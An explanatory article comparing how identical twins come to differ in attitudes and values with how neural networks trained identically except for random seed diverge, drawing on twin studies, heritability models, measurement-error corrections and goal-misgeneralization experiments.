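# Identical twins who differ in values and neural networks that differ only in random seed

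## The question, and what twins and training runs each hold fixed

Identical twins grow from one fertilized egg and carry almost the same DNA. They resemble each other in temperament and opinion as well as in looks, but even twins raised in the same home disagree a good deal on matters such as the death penalty or the importance of tradition. Artificial neural networks show a similar pattern. Engineers can train two networks on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The two networks can score equally well on the usual tests and still respond differently to situations that were not in their training data.

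Suppose two learners have the same built-in sense of which outcomes are good and bad, and live in similar surroundings. Will they come to value the same things? If so, anyone who knew the built-in part and the surroundings could predict roughly what a learner would end up caring about. If not, something else also shapes what they value. Nobody can test this cleanly on people, and twins are the nearest substitute. Anyone with enough computing power can come close to a clean test on networks.

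### Reward functions and learned values

A reward function is a rule, inborn or programmed, that scores outcomes as good or bad during learning. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being told which action was correct. After each action the program receives a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the program so that actions leading to higher numbers become more likely.

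Learned values are what a person or trained system pursues after learning. In people, they include attitudes, which are evaluations of particular things such as the death penalty, and values in the narrower sense, which are broad priorities such as tradition or fairness.

A program that learns noughts and crosses shows how one gives rise to the other. It keeps a table with one number for each position on the board, its estimate $V$ of the chance of winning from there. Won positions get 1, lost or drawn positions get 0, and every other position starts at 0.5. After a move takes the program from position $s$ to position $s'$, it shifts the earlier estimate a little toward the later one:

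$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the move wins the game, the estimate for the position just before the win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Over many games the credit spreads back to positions several moves earlier, none of which pays anything in itself. A position that the program never reaches keeps its starting guess of 0.5. Two programs with the same scoring rule but different early games will therefore rate some positions differently. If they keep trying everything against the same opponent, and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate, both tables converge on the true chances and the disagreement disappears. (Engineers call such a table a value function. It is a forecast of reward, which is a narrower thing than learned values.)

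Hunger is the obvious human case. Food is rewarding to a hungry person, and some tastes are rewarding from the start. Babies like sweetness at birth and saltiness from four or five months, and they often reject bitter and sour tastes (Jakobsen, Byrne and Andersen, 2026, *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies*). But no baby is born liking miso soup or Danish rye bread. Children in Osaka and Aarhus start with much the same innate preferences and come to like different foods.

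People start learning to like flavours early in life. In a classic experiment described in *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life*, infants whose mothers drank carrot juice late in pregnancy or early in breastfeeding accepted carrot-flavoured cereal more readily than other infants did. Adults keep learning too. Jakobsen and her colleagues gave 70 Danish adults twelve portions of fava beans to eat at home over three weeks. One group ate the beans plain, another ate them with a barbecue spice they already liked, and a third ate a version meant to associate the beans with extra calories. Only the group that ate plain beans came to like them significantly more. This result doesn't fit well with the simple idea that people come to like a taste because something rewarding came with it, though each group had 25 people or fewer, so the study could have missed modest effects. There is good evidence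 that animals learn to like flavours paired with calories, but Jakobsen and colleagues note that the effect is more elusive in humans.

People also differ in inborn traits, such as how well they detect bitterness. Tastes common to all humans cannot alone explain why populations vary so much in what they like, and *The Influence of Taste Liking* attributes this variety to inborn characteristics and learning acting together. So when two strangers disagree about coffee, either could be responsible. Comparing identical twins is useful because it removes most of the inborn difference.

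A trained program can show the gap between reward and learned values more clearly than a family can. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent (a program that acts in an environment) on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It seemed to have learned to go right.

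Levels with the coin elsewhere were out of distribution for this agent, meaning unlike those it was trained on. The difference between the two goals could show up only on such levels, because an agent seeking the coin and an agent seeking the right-hand wall do the same thing on the training levels.

Another team's paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment, got the same result, and then varied the coin's position during training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went for the coin wherever it later appeared. The reward rule was the same and only the levels had changed. The words "similar surroundings" in the question therefore matter a great deal, because even a small difference in surroundings can change which goal an agent learns if it separates two goals that otherwise go together.

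### What identical twins share, and how researchers score it

Identical, or monozygotic (MZ), twins develop from a single fertilized egg. Their genomes differ slightly because cells pick up mutations from the earliest divisions onward, so an embryo's cells already differ genetically when it splits, as *Clonal dynamics of monozygotic twinning in early human embryogenesis* explains. *Functional landscape of genome-wide postzygotic somatic mutations between monozygotic twins* reports agreement above 99% between the sequenced genomes of twins in 30 healthy pairs from a twin centre in Osaka.

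Estimates of how many early mutations differ between identical twins vary with the method. Jonsson and colleagues studied 381 pairs and found an average of about 5.2, with none in some pairs and more than 100 in others. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome*, which cites that figure, found only one such mutation in five pairs, possibly because its sequencing was less thorough. The essay *Heritability* gives a much higher estimate of about 360 per pair. All of these numbers are tiny compared with the roughly three billion letters of DNA in the genome, so identical twins seem to start with nearly the same instructions for growing a reward system.

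To measure how alike twins are in some respect, researchers give the same test or questionnaire to many pairs and compute the twin correlation, which runs from 0 (partners agree no more than strangers do) to 1 (partners agree perfectly). One common version splits the variation in scores into a part between pairs, $\sigma_B^2$, and a part within pairs, $\sigma_W^2$:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}$$

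A correlation that is large by the standards of social science can still leave large differences between twins. If the correlation is $r$, the root-mean-square gap between twins is $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the gap between two strangers. For attitudes, where correlations mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.6, the gap between twins is about 84% to 63% of the gap between strangers.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much genes cause the trait in any one person. Genes cause people to grow arms, but the heritability of the number of arms is low because most people with fewer than two lost one by accident. Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who come from two eggs and share about half of their varying genes. A Macmillan psychology textbook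 explains that if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genetic differences are contributing to the variation, and a larger gap points to a larger contribution.

### What a random seed changes

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training alters step by step until the network does its task well. Typically the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order, and when training on images, the program often randomly crops or flips each picture. A computer produces these "random" numbers by formula from a starting number, the random seed, so the same seed always yields the same sequence. A training run is the whole process from starting weights to finished model.

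Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, defines a training configuration as the data, the network's design, the learning algorithm and all its settings, so that only the seed remains to determine the outcome. This definition makes the comparison with twins precise. Jordan could repeat one configuration 60,000 times and look at the whole spread of results, whereas twin researchers get two people per genome.

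Fixing the seed does not fix everything about a training run. *The FID Lottery* (2026) studied an image-generating model that draws on separate random sources for its starting weights, the order of its data and the noise added at each training step. The researchers fixed all of these and trained the model 24 times, but one source of variation remained. Graphics chips working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

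Whether such details affect behaviour depends on which inputs one tests. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to judge strings of parentheses as acceptable or not. A network could check that the string had as many opening as closing parentheses, or that they were properly nested. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly, because every training string satisfied both or broke both.

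All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not properly nested. Some networks accepted these strings almost every time, and others mostly rejected them. A small group used a cruder rule based only on the first symbol. Network depth and a setting that keeps weights small most influenced which rule a network followed, but the seed also mattered among networks with two or three layers.

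These networks, like most in research on seeds, learned from labelled examples. Their training used a loss function, which scores how wrong each answer is, rather than a reward function in the strict sense. For the present question, the loss function serves the same purpose as a reward function, because it is the fixed standard that training pushes the learner toward.

### The two comparisons side by side

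| | Identical twins | Two training runs with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Same: the built-in part** | Genome, apart from a few mutations, and so nearly the same inborn reward system | Network design, learning algorithm, settings, and the reward or loss function, all exactly |
| **Same: the surroundings** | Parents, home and neighbourhood if they grow up together; usually only the country and the period if they grow up apart | The full set of training examples, or the same simulated environment |
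| **Different: the starting point** | Fine detail of the brain, which chance affects as it grows | Starting weights |
| **Different: the experience** | Friends, teachers, illnesses, jobs, luck | Order of the examples; for agents, also whatever situations their own actions lead them into |
| **Different: the measurement** | Answers to a questionnaire can shift from one day to the next | Little, if the network gives a fixed answer to each input |

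The comparison is imperfect, mostly because twins share less than training runs do. Two training runs have the same reward function because they use the same code. Twins share a genome, which has to grow into a brain before there is any reward system, so their reward functions may differ slightly. Twins also live different lives, even under one roof. Two networks that learn from the same labelled examples are more like two people who lived through the same events in a different order. Agents that learn by acting resemble twins more closely, since their early choices affect what they learn from later.

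People who argue about reward and values have drawn opposite conclusions from twins. Some conclude that a shared reward function is not enough to fix what a learner values, because twins with the same genes and the same home still end up with different attitudes. Others conclude that the reward function must account for much of what people value, because twins who grew up in different homes are still much alike. The second view fits the argument in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that people gradually settle into whatever patterns of thought and behaviour best suit their inborn reward function.

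## How alike identical twins are in attitudes and values

Identical twins' attitudes usually correlate at 0.3 to 0.6, and some measures of religion and authoritarianism correlate more strongly. Identical twins who grew up in different homes seem to agree about as much as those who grew up together. But this evidence comes from a few dozen separated pairs, so it is weaker than people often assume.

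### What a correlation means for one pair

Suppose a questionnaire gives scores that follow the familiar bell curve, with the average set to 0 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) set to 1. If the twin correlation is $r$, the scores of two twins behave like

$$X = Z_1, \qquad Y = r\,Z_1 + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z_2$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent draws from the bell curve. Now plot each pair as a point with coordinates $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The cloud of points is round, so a pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. $X$ and $Y$ have the same sign in a fixed share of those directions, and that share is the chance that both twins fall on the same side of the median:

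$$P(\text{same side}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The typical gap in the table below comes from the $\sqrt{1-r}$ rule given earlier. If scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of twins is further apart than a random pair of strangers with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{1-r}$.

| Twin correlation | Both twins on the same side of the median | Typical gap, relative to strangers | Twins further apart than a random pair of strangers |
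|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 84% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 71% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 63% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 45% | 27% |

At a correlation of 0.5, which researchers would call large, one twin is above the median and the other below it in a third of identical pairs. If one twin is more traditional than about 84% of people (one standard deviation above average), there is still a 28% chance that the other is less traditional than average.

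Real scores don't follow the bell curve exactly. Four questions with five possible answers each can give only 17 different totals, and in a secular country many people will score at or near the bottom of a religiosity scale. The percentages are therefore approximate, though probably not bad approximations for longer questionnaires.

### Twins who grew up together

*Transmission of social attitudes* (Martin, Eaves and colleagues, 1986), an early large study, combined data from Australia and England. It covered more than 4,500 pairs of identical and fraternal twins, according to Pincock in *Are politics in your DNA?* The Australians answered fifty two-way questions, which gave each person a score for conservatism. The British sample rated forty statements on a five-point scale, which gave scores for radicalism and tough-mindedness.

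*Missing compared to what?* (Feldman and Ramachandran, 2018) criticizes this line of research but reports its estimates. For Australian conservatism, genes accounted for an estimated 56% of the variation among men and 69% among women, and culture passed on by parents accounted for none. In this kind of model, identical twins are alike only because of genes and shared culture, so these shares imply twin correlations of about 0.56 and 0.69. For British radicalism, the implied correlations are 0.72 for men and 0.36 for women. It is hard to see why identical twin brothers in Britain should be so much more alike in their politics than identical twin sisters, and the gap may mostly reflect how unstable such estimates are.

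Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, measured two political orientations in Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience, convention and order. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups in society standing above others. In all, 708 complete pairs, identical and fraternal combined, answered long questionnaires on both.

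Their model attributed 37% of the variation in authoritarianism to the nonshared environment, which is the part left after genes and family upbringing and which includes measurement error. The 95% interval ran from 32% to 43%. For social dominance the share was 68%, with an interval from 60% to 76%. Subtracting these from 100% gives the identical-twin correlation that the model implies:

- **Authoritarianism:** about 0.63 (0.57 to 0.68)
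- **Social dominance:** about 0.32 (0.24 to 0.40)
- **Trust in other people:** about 0.32 (0.23 to 0.40)
- **Altruistic acts, such as giving blood:** about 0.40 (0.31 to 0.48)

The same people filled in all four questionnaires, and identical twins were about twice as alike on authoritarianism as on social dominance. Poorer measurement of social dominance doesn't explain the difference, because its items were more consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.85 for social dominance and 0.75 for authoritarianism). How alike twins are in their values seems to depend on which value is measured.

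Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, studied the same two orientations in much younger Germans. They sampled 1,440 families, including 583 complete identical pairs who were on average 15, 21 or 27 years old, along with many of their parents and siblings. Each orientation was measured with only four questions, and the answers were only loosely consistent (alphas of 0.59 and 0.50), so the researchers also fitted a model that removes random error. In that model, influences unique to one twin accounted for 14% of the variation in authoritarianism and 37% in social dominance. This implies that identical twins would correlate at about 0.86 and 0.63 if the questions were free of error. A 2016 study by Kandler's group, which combined the twins' own answers with ratings by people who knew them, found error-corrected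 correlations of 0.88 and 0.66.

The German correlations are far higher than the Norwegian ones partly because they were corrected for measurement error. Dividing the Norwegian correlations by the reliability of each questionnaire, a rough version of the same correction, gives 0.84 for authoritarianism and 0.38 for social dominance. The results from the two countries are then close for authoritarianism but still differ for social dominance. Age may be one reason, since the Norwegians had been living separate lives for decades, while most of the Germans had recently left home or still lived there.

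The studies also differ on why twins are alike. In the 2016 German study, fraternal twins correlated at 0.62 on social dominance, almost as high as the 0.66 for identical twins, which points to shared surroundings rather than genes. In Norway, genes accounted for an estimated 30% of the variation in social dominance and shared surroundings for only 2%.

People tend to marry people who think like them, which is one source of bias in twin comparisons. The German twins' mothers and fathers correlated at 0.45 on authoritarianism and 0.42 on social dominance. Fraternal twins of like-minded parents share more than the usual half of the relevant genes and so resemble each other more, while identical twins already share all their genes. This shrinks the gap between the two kinds of twins, so a simple comparison overestimates the influence of the home and underestimates that of genes.

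Studies that include the wider family can adjust for this. The most extensive is *Comparing the biological and cultural inheritance of personality and social attitudes*, by Eaves, Heath and colleagues. It used answers from 29,691 Americans to mailed questionnaires on six kinds of attitude, from taxation to religion. About half of them were twins, and the rest were the twins' parents, spouses, siblings and adult children.

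### Twins who grew up apart

Twins who share a home may agree because of their genes or because of the home. Separating them would tell the two apart, and adoption has occasionally done this. If $h^2$ is the share of variation that goes with genes and $c^2$ the share that goes with the home, the expected correlations for identical twins are

$$r_{\text{together}} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{\text{apart}} = h^2 + \rho\,c^2$$

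where $\rho$ (rho) is how similar the two separate homes are in the respects that matter. If the homes are no more alike than two homes picked at random, $\rho$ is 0. The correlation between separated twins then measures the genetic share directly, and whatever extra agreement the other twins show comes from the home.

The best-known study of separated twins is the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which the psychologist Thomas Bouchard and his colleagues began in 1979. They looked for twins separated in infancy and gave more than 100 sets of twins or triplets a week of psychological and medical tests. Their 1990 paper in *Science*, *Sources of human psychological differences*, compared the separated identical twins with identical twins who grew up together. The table gives its figures for social attitudes, with 95% intervals calculated from the number of pairs.

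| Measure | Identical twins reared apart | Identical twins reared together |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity (average of two scales) | 0.49 (0.16 to 0.72), 31 pairs | 0.51 (0.44 to 0.57), 458 pairs |
| Traditionalism scale | 0.53 (0.28 to 0.71), 44 pairs | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.57), 401 pairs |
| Single questions on other social attitudes (average of 14) | 0.34, 42 pairs | 0.28, 421 pairs |

If the results are taken at face value, growing up in the same home did not make the twins any more alike. Waller, Kojetin and colleagues (1990) looked more closely at religion in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Religious Interests, Attitudes, and Values*. They gave five scales, covering fundamentalism, religious values and interest in religious activities and jobs, to 53 identical and 31 fraternal pairs who had grown up apart. On two of the scales, they compared these twins' answers with those of 458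 identical and 363 fraternal pairs who had grown up together. From their models, they estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 50% of the variation in scores on each of the five scales.

Twins might agree on a questionnaire only because they share a style of answering, such as wanting to look good. Bouchard, McGue and colleagues checked for this in *Intrinsic and extrinsic religiousness*, a study of 35 identical and 37 fraternal pairs who had grown up apart. Their two scales distinguish treating religion as an end in itself from valuing it for benefits such as company or comfort. Scores were unrelated to several measures of response style, so a shared wish to look good doesn't seem to explain the resemblance.

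The conclusion that the home adds nothing is less certain for authoritarianism. Kandler and colleagues report that earlier twin studies, including one from the Minnesota group, attributed 30% to 50% of the variation in authoritarianism to genes and 10% to 30% to the environment twins share. The Norwegian estimate for shared environment was 30%, with an interval from 15% to 44%.

### How far to trust the separated pairs

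The samples of separated twins are small, so the estimates are imprecise. For religiosity, the interval for the correlation between separated twins extends down to 0.16, while twins who grew up together correlated at 0.51. These figures are compatible with the home accounting for a third of the variation or for none of it. Identical twins who grew up apart are rare everywhere. The *Swedish Adoption/Twin Study of Aging* began with 99 such pairs, and only 72 of them answered a later questionnaire.

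Separated twins also don't grow up in random homes. Feldman and Ramachandran point out that the two homes may belong to the same extended family, and that researchers had usually set the similarity between them to zero. If the homes are in fact similar, this assumption inflates the genetic share more when the home has more influence on the trait, and not at all when it has none. Take the Norwegian estimates for authoritarianism, 0.32 for genes and 0.30 for shared surroundings, and suppose that the homes of separated twins correlate at 0.5 ($\rho = 0.5$). The twins would then correlate at 0.47, and a researcher who assumed unrelated homes would report a genetic share of 47% instead of 32%.

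Contact between the twins is another problem. The average Minnesota pair had been apart for about thirty years before they met again, but by the time of testing they had spent a total of around two years in contact. That is long enough for them to have influenced each other's politics or religion. Twins who find they have a lot in common may also be keener to stay in touch and to volunteer for a study, which would raise the correlation even if neither had influenced the other.

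Similar homes and later contact would also make fraternal twins raised apart more alike, so comparing them with separated identical twins helps check for these problems. If the identical twins are much more alike, genes are the likelier reason. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart IQ Study*, criticizes the *Science* paper for leaving the fraternal correlations out of its IQ analysis. He notes that in the nearly complete data published after 2000, the two groups' IQ correlations did not differ significantly.

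His criticism concerns IQ, and Waller and colleagues did include fraternal pairs in their work on religion. But 31 fraternal pairs are too few for a strong check. If their correlation were 0.25, half that of the identical twins, the 95% interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.55.

Finally, the Minnesota twins came mostly from a few English-speaking countries and grew up in the same few decades, so nearly all of them learned much the same ideas about marriage, church and government whichever family took them in. A study of this kind can show that swapping one such home for another makes little difference to a person's attitudes, but not what would happen to a twin who grew up in a different culture or century. Differences that large may be where surroundings most affect learned values. Kleppesto and colleagues give a similar warning about their Norwegian sample, which was culturally uniform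 and had a fairly narrow range of incomes and education.

### Why single questions give lower correlations

In the Minnesota table, identical twins' answers to single questions correlated at around 0.3, while their scores on whole scales correlated at around 0.5. The gap appeared both in twins raised apart and in twins raised together, so it has to do with the questions.

An answer to one question, say on whether courts are too lenient, depends partly on a broad outlook such as conservatism. It also depends on how the person reads the wording, on their mood, and on opinions that concern courts and little else. When a researcher adds up many questions, the broad outlook counts every time, while the rest mostly cancels out. If a single question has reliability $\rho_1$ as a measure of the broad outlook, then $k$ questions of the same quality have reliability

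$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

and the observed twin correlation is roughly $\rho_k$ times the correlation in the broad outlook itself.

Suppose twins correlate at 0.7 in their true conservatism, and each question has a reliability of 0.25. The observed correlation would be about 0.18 with one question, 0.40 with four and 0.59 with sixteen. Studies of the same twins could therefore report very different correlations depending on how many questions they asked.

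This arithmetic makes single questions look worse than they are, because it treats everything specific to a question as noise. Identical twins may also share views on courts in particular, which would raise their correlation on that question. A total score also hides real disagreement, since two twins can have the same score for conservatism while one supports the death penalty and the other opposes it. For what somebody values in a specific case, the lower correlations for single questions may be more accurate than the higher ones for scales.

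Values in the narrow sense, as broad priorities, fall somewhere in between. Researchers most often measure them using the framework of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic values, including power, security, tradition and benevolence. His questionnaires usually have only a few questions for each value. Researchers often subtract a person's average rating, so that the scores reflect relative priorities rather than a tendency to rate everything as important. With so few questions per value, twin correlations would probably be modest even if twins had quite similar priorities. In *Beyond Culture and the Family*, Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020) reviewed the twin studies of values and concluded that genes, along with experiences that twins don't share, account for most of the differences between people, while the shared home accounts for little.

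### Adolescents and adults

How alike twins are, and why, also depends on their age. Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues (2018) summarize two studies of this in *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*. Eaves and colleagues studied twins aged 9 to 75 and found that shared environment explained a large part of the differences in conservatism among those under 20, while genes mattered most among adults. Hatemi and colleagues found that genes had almost no influence on political attitudes at around age 10. Environmental influences peaked at about 17, and genetic influences became substantial only from about 21.

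Such a shift need not change how alike identical twins are. Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked 169 identical and 104 fraternal pairs of male twins, with an average age of 33, how religious they were now and how religious they had been while growing up. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes their results.

| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genetic share | Shared surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
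| Religiousness while growing up, as recalled | 0.69 | 0.59 | 12% | 56% |
| Religiousness now | 0.62 | 0.42 | 44% | 18% |

The correlation for identical twins barely changed between the two periods. With 169 pairs, the 95% intervals of about 0.60 to 0.76 and 0.52 to 0.70 overlap widely. Fraternal twins became less alike, so the estimated genetic share rose. Doubling the difference between the identical and fraternal correlations, the usual shortcut for estimating that share, gives 20% for the earlier period and 40% for the later one, not far from the full model's 12% and 44%.

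A plausible explanation is that parents largely decide their children's religion. A family that goes to church takes both twins along, whatever their temperaments. After leaving home, people choose for themselves, and those with similar dispositions tend to make similar choices. Kandler and colleagues give the example of young adults with conservative leanings who pick news sources and friends that confirm them. Identical twins could make much the same choices even while living in different cities. This fits the idea that people gradually settle into whatever suits their inborn reward system.

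The Koenig figures for the earlier period are based on memory, though. Two men in their thirties who remember the same churchgoing household may give similar answers about themselves as teenagers even if they felt quite differently from each other at the time.

The German study, which tested teenagers directly, found instead that 15-year-old twins were less alike than adult twins in both authoritarianism and social dominance. This may be because the teenagers' political views varied less overall. If most 15-year-olds have not yet formed strong views, pairs differ little from each other, and the random part of each answer makes up more of the total variation. For example, if the variation between pairs equals the variation within them, the correlation is 0.5. If the variation between pairs then doubles as people form firmer opinions, while the variation within pairs stays the same, the correlation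 rises to 0.67.

Kandler and colleagues preregistered a prediction that genetic differences would grow with age. They found no significant growth, although their three age groups were probably too small to detect moderate growth. Surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings did have a growing influence on authoritarianism, which was negligible at 15 and significant among the adults.

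They suggest that young adults talk more about politics once they can vote, and that twins talk to each other and have friends in common. If this is right, adult twins are alike partly because they influence each other, and not only because they share genes and parents. Two training runs of a network cannot influence each other.

The German data come from a single survey, so the 15-year-olds and the 27-year-olds are different people, born more than ten years apart. Some of the apparent effect of age could be a difference between generations.

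## How much of the difference between twins is measurement error or experience

The Norwegian study attributed over a third of the variation in authoritarianism, and over two thirds of the variation in social dominance, to the nonshared environment. That category includes the effects of different friends, teachers and jobs, but also measurement error, which isn't a difference in values.

### Genes, the shared home and everything else

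Researchers usually split the variation with the ACE model, which treats each person's score as a sum:

$$Y = A + C + E$$

$A$ is the combined effect of the person's genes, $C$ (for "common") is the effect of surroundings that make twins in the same family alike, and $E$ is the effect of everything else. The A stands for "additive", meaning that each genetic variant adds its own small amount regardless of the person's other variants. If the three parts are independent, their shares of the variation, $h^2$, $c^2$ and $e^2$, add up to 1.

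Identical twins who grow up together have the same $A$ and the same $C$, so only $E$ can make their scores differ. Fraternal twins also have the same $C$, but on average they have only half of the genetic part in common. This gives

$$r_{MZ} = h^2 + c^2, \qquad r_{DZ} = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + c^2$$

where DZ (dizygotic) marks the fraternal twins. Solving for the shares,

$$h^2 = 2(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ}), \qquad c^2 = 2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}, \qquad e^2 = 1 - r_{MZ}$$

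The first formula, the doubling shortcut, gives a genetic share of 40% for current religiousness in Koenig's study. The other two give 22% for the shared home and 38% for $E$.

Of the three estimates, $E$ depends on the fewest assumptions, because it doesn't use the fraternal twins. The other two can be badly wrong when a gene's effect depends on which other genes a person has. Fraternal twins then resemble each other less than the model predicts, because they share about half of their genes but only about a quarter of the pairs of genes, according to *Heritability*. If single genes accounted for 20% of the variation in a trait, pairs of genes for 30%, and the home for nothing, identical twins would correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.175. The formulas would then put the genetic share at 65% and the home's share at −15%, which is impossible, but they would still give the correct value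 of 50% for $E$.

$E = 1 - r$ only works for identical twins who grew up together. If they grew up apart, their homes differed too, so $1 - r$ also includes some of $C$.

Eric Turkheimer's *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000) distinguishes two senses of "nonshared". An event can be nonshared because only one sibling lived through it, or because it made the siblings different, even if both lived through it. The $E$ in the model is nonshared only in the second sense. Plomin's *Nonshared environment* (2024) gives the example of parents' divorce, which happens to both children but may affect each differently. Plomin adds that "nongenetic" would be more accurate than "environment", since some of $E$ may come from inside the body.

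The table combines two lists of what can make siblings differ, Plomin's and the one in the Slate Star Codex blog post *Non-Shared Environment Doesn’t Just Mean Schools And Peers*.

| What goes into $E$ | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | One twin is tired and misreads a question |
| Luck | One twin's boss rewards good work, while the other's boss promotes his college friends |
| Accidents and illness | One twin has a serious motorcycle crash |
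| Different relationships | Parents treat the twins differently, or the twins have different teachers and friends |
| Different reactions to the same event | Their parents' divorce upsets one twin more than the other |
| Biological chance | The twins' brains and immune systems develop slightly differently |

### Taking out the measurement error

Suppose that a questionnaire score is the person's true attitude plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true attitudes. If the twins' errors are unrelated, they add to the spread of scores without making twins any more alike. The observed correlation is then the true one multiplied by the reliability, and to undo this,

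$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\text{reliability}}$$

If twins' attitude scores have an observed correlation of 0.45 and a reliability of 0.75, the true correlation is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. The remaining 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 of the variation in scores splits into 0.25 of measurement error (one minus the reliability) and 0.30 of real difference between the twins. As a share of the variation in true attitudes, the real difference is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, which is one minus the true correlation.

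The table shows the same calculation for the Norwegian study and for a German study, *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* (Nikstat and Riemann, 2022). The German twins rated their own problems, such as anxiety and trouble with other children. The reliability in each case is Cronbach's alpha.

| | Observed correlation | Reliability | Error | Real difference | Corrected correlation |
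|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Authoritarianism, Norwegian adults | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Social dominance, Norwegian adults | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Emotional and peer problems, German 11-year-olds | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Measurement error makes up about two thirds of the difference between twins in authoritarianism, but less than a quarter in social dominance. Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire would not make the Norwegian twins look much alike on social dominance, unless alpha badly overstates the current one's reliability.

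The estimated share of measurement error depends heavily on how researchers measure reliability. Cronbach's alpha uses answers from a single sitting, so it counts a bad mood that affects every answer as part of the true attitude. It also counts a firm opinion that concerns only one question as error. Researchers can instead repeat the test a few weeks later, which helps separate the mood from the attitude, but if they wait ten years, they will count real changes of mind as error. If the observed correlation between twins is 0.45, the corrected correlation is 0.50 with a reliability of 0.90 and 0.75 with a reliability of 0.60.

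The correction also assumes that the twins' errors are unrelated. Twins who fill in the questionnaire sitting together, or who both tend to agree with whatever statement they read, will make similar errors. The observed correlation is then too high, and dividing by the reliability raises it further.

Correcting for measurement error doesn't remove all the effects of luck. Slate Star Codex gives the hypothetical example of identical twins who both sell drugs in Philadelphia, one of whom happens to sell to an undercover policeman. A researcher who measures criminality by convictions will find that the twins differ. The measure will look perfectly reliable, because checking the court records again will give the same result. Questionnaires about attitudes mostly avoid this problem, but it would affect a study that judged people's values by what had happened to them, such as whether a church had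 ever chosen them as an elder.

### Asking friends as well

People can also be consistently wrong about themselves, and asking them more questions won't fix that. Riemann and Kandler (2010), in *Construct Validation Using Multitrait-Multimethod-Twin Data*, combined twins' descriptions of their own personalities with descriptions by people who knew them. According to Slate Star Codex, they attributed about 85% of the variation in personality to genes and 15% to the nonshared environment. In studies that rely on self-descriptions, the estimates are usually about 40% for genes and 60% for the nonshared environment.

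A simplified version shows how a second rater helps. Twin 1 describes himself, and a friend of twin 2 describes twin 2. No one rater produced both descriptions, so if they agree, it is probably because the twins really are alike. The agreement will be weak, since both raters make mistakes. To find out how weak, compare twin 1's description of himself with his own friend's description of him, because the same two kinds of mistake affect that comparison too. Dividing one by the other cancels the mistakes:

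$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{corr}(\text{twin 1 on himself},\ \text{friend on twin 2})}{\text{corr}(\text{twin 1 on himself},\ \text{friend on twin 1})}$$

If the two correlations were 0.40 and 0.50, the twins' real personalities would correlate at 0.80. In practice, researchers fit one model to all the ratings at once. Kandler, Riemann and colleagues (2010) did this for 919 pairs of twins in *Sources of Variance in Personality Facets*, to separate genetic influences on personality from genetic influences on how each kind of rater sees it.

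If identical twins' self-descriptions correlate at 0.40 and their real personalities at 0.85, the reliability of a self-description must be 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47. That is lower than for any questionnaire in the table above, so careless answers are probably not the whole explanation. The method must also be removing the stable part of people's view of themselves that their friends don't share. Riemann and Kandler found genetic influences on this part too, which means that identical twins see themselves in similar ways that their friends don't pick up.

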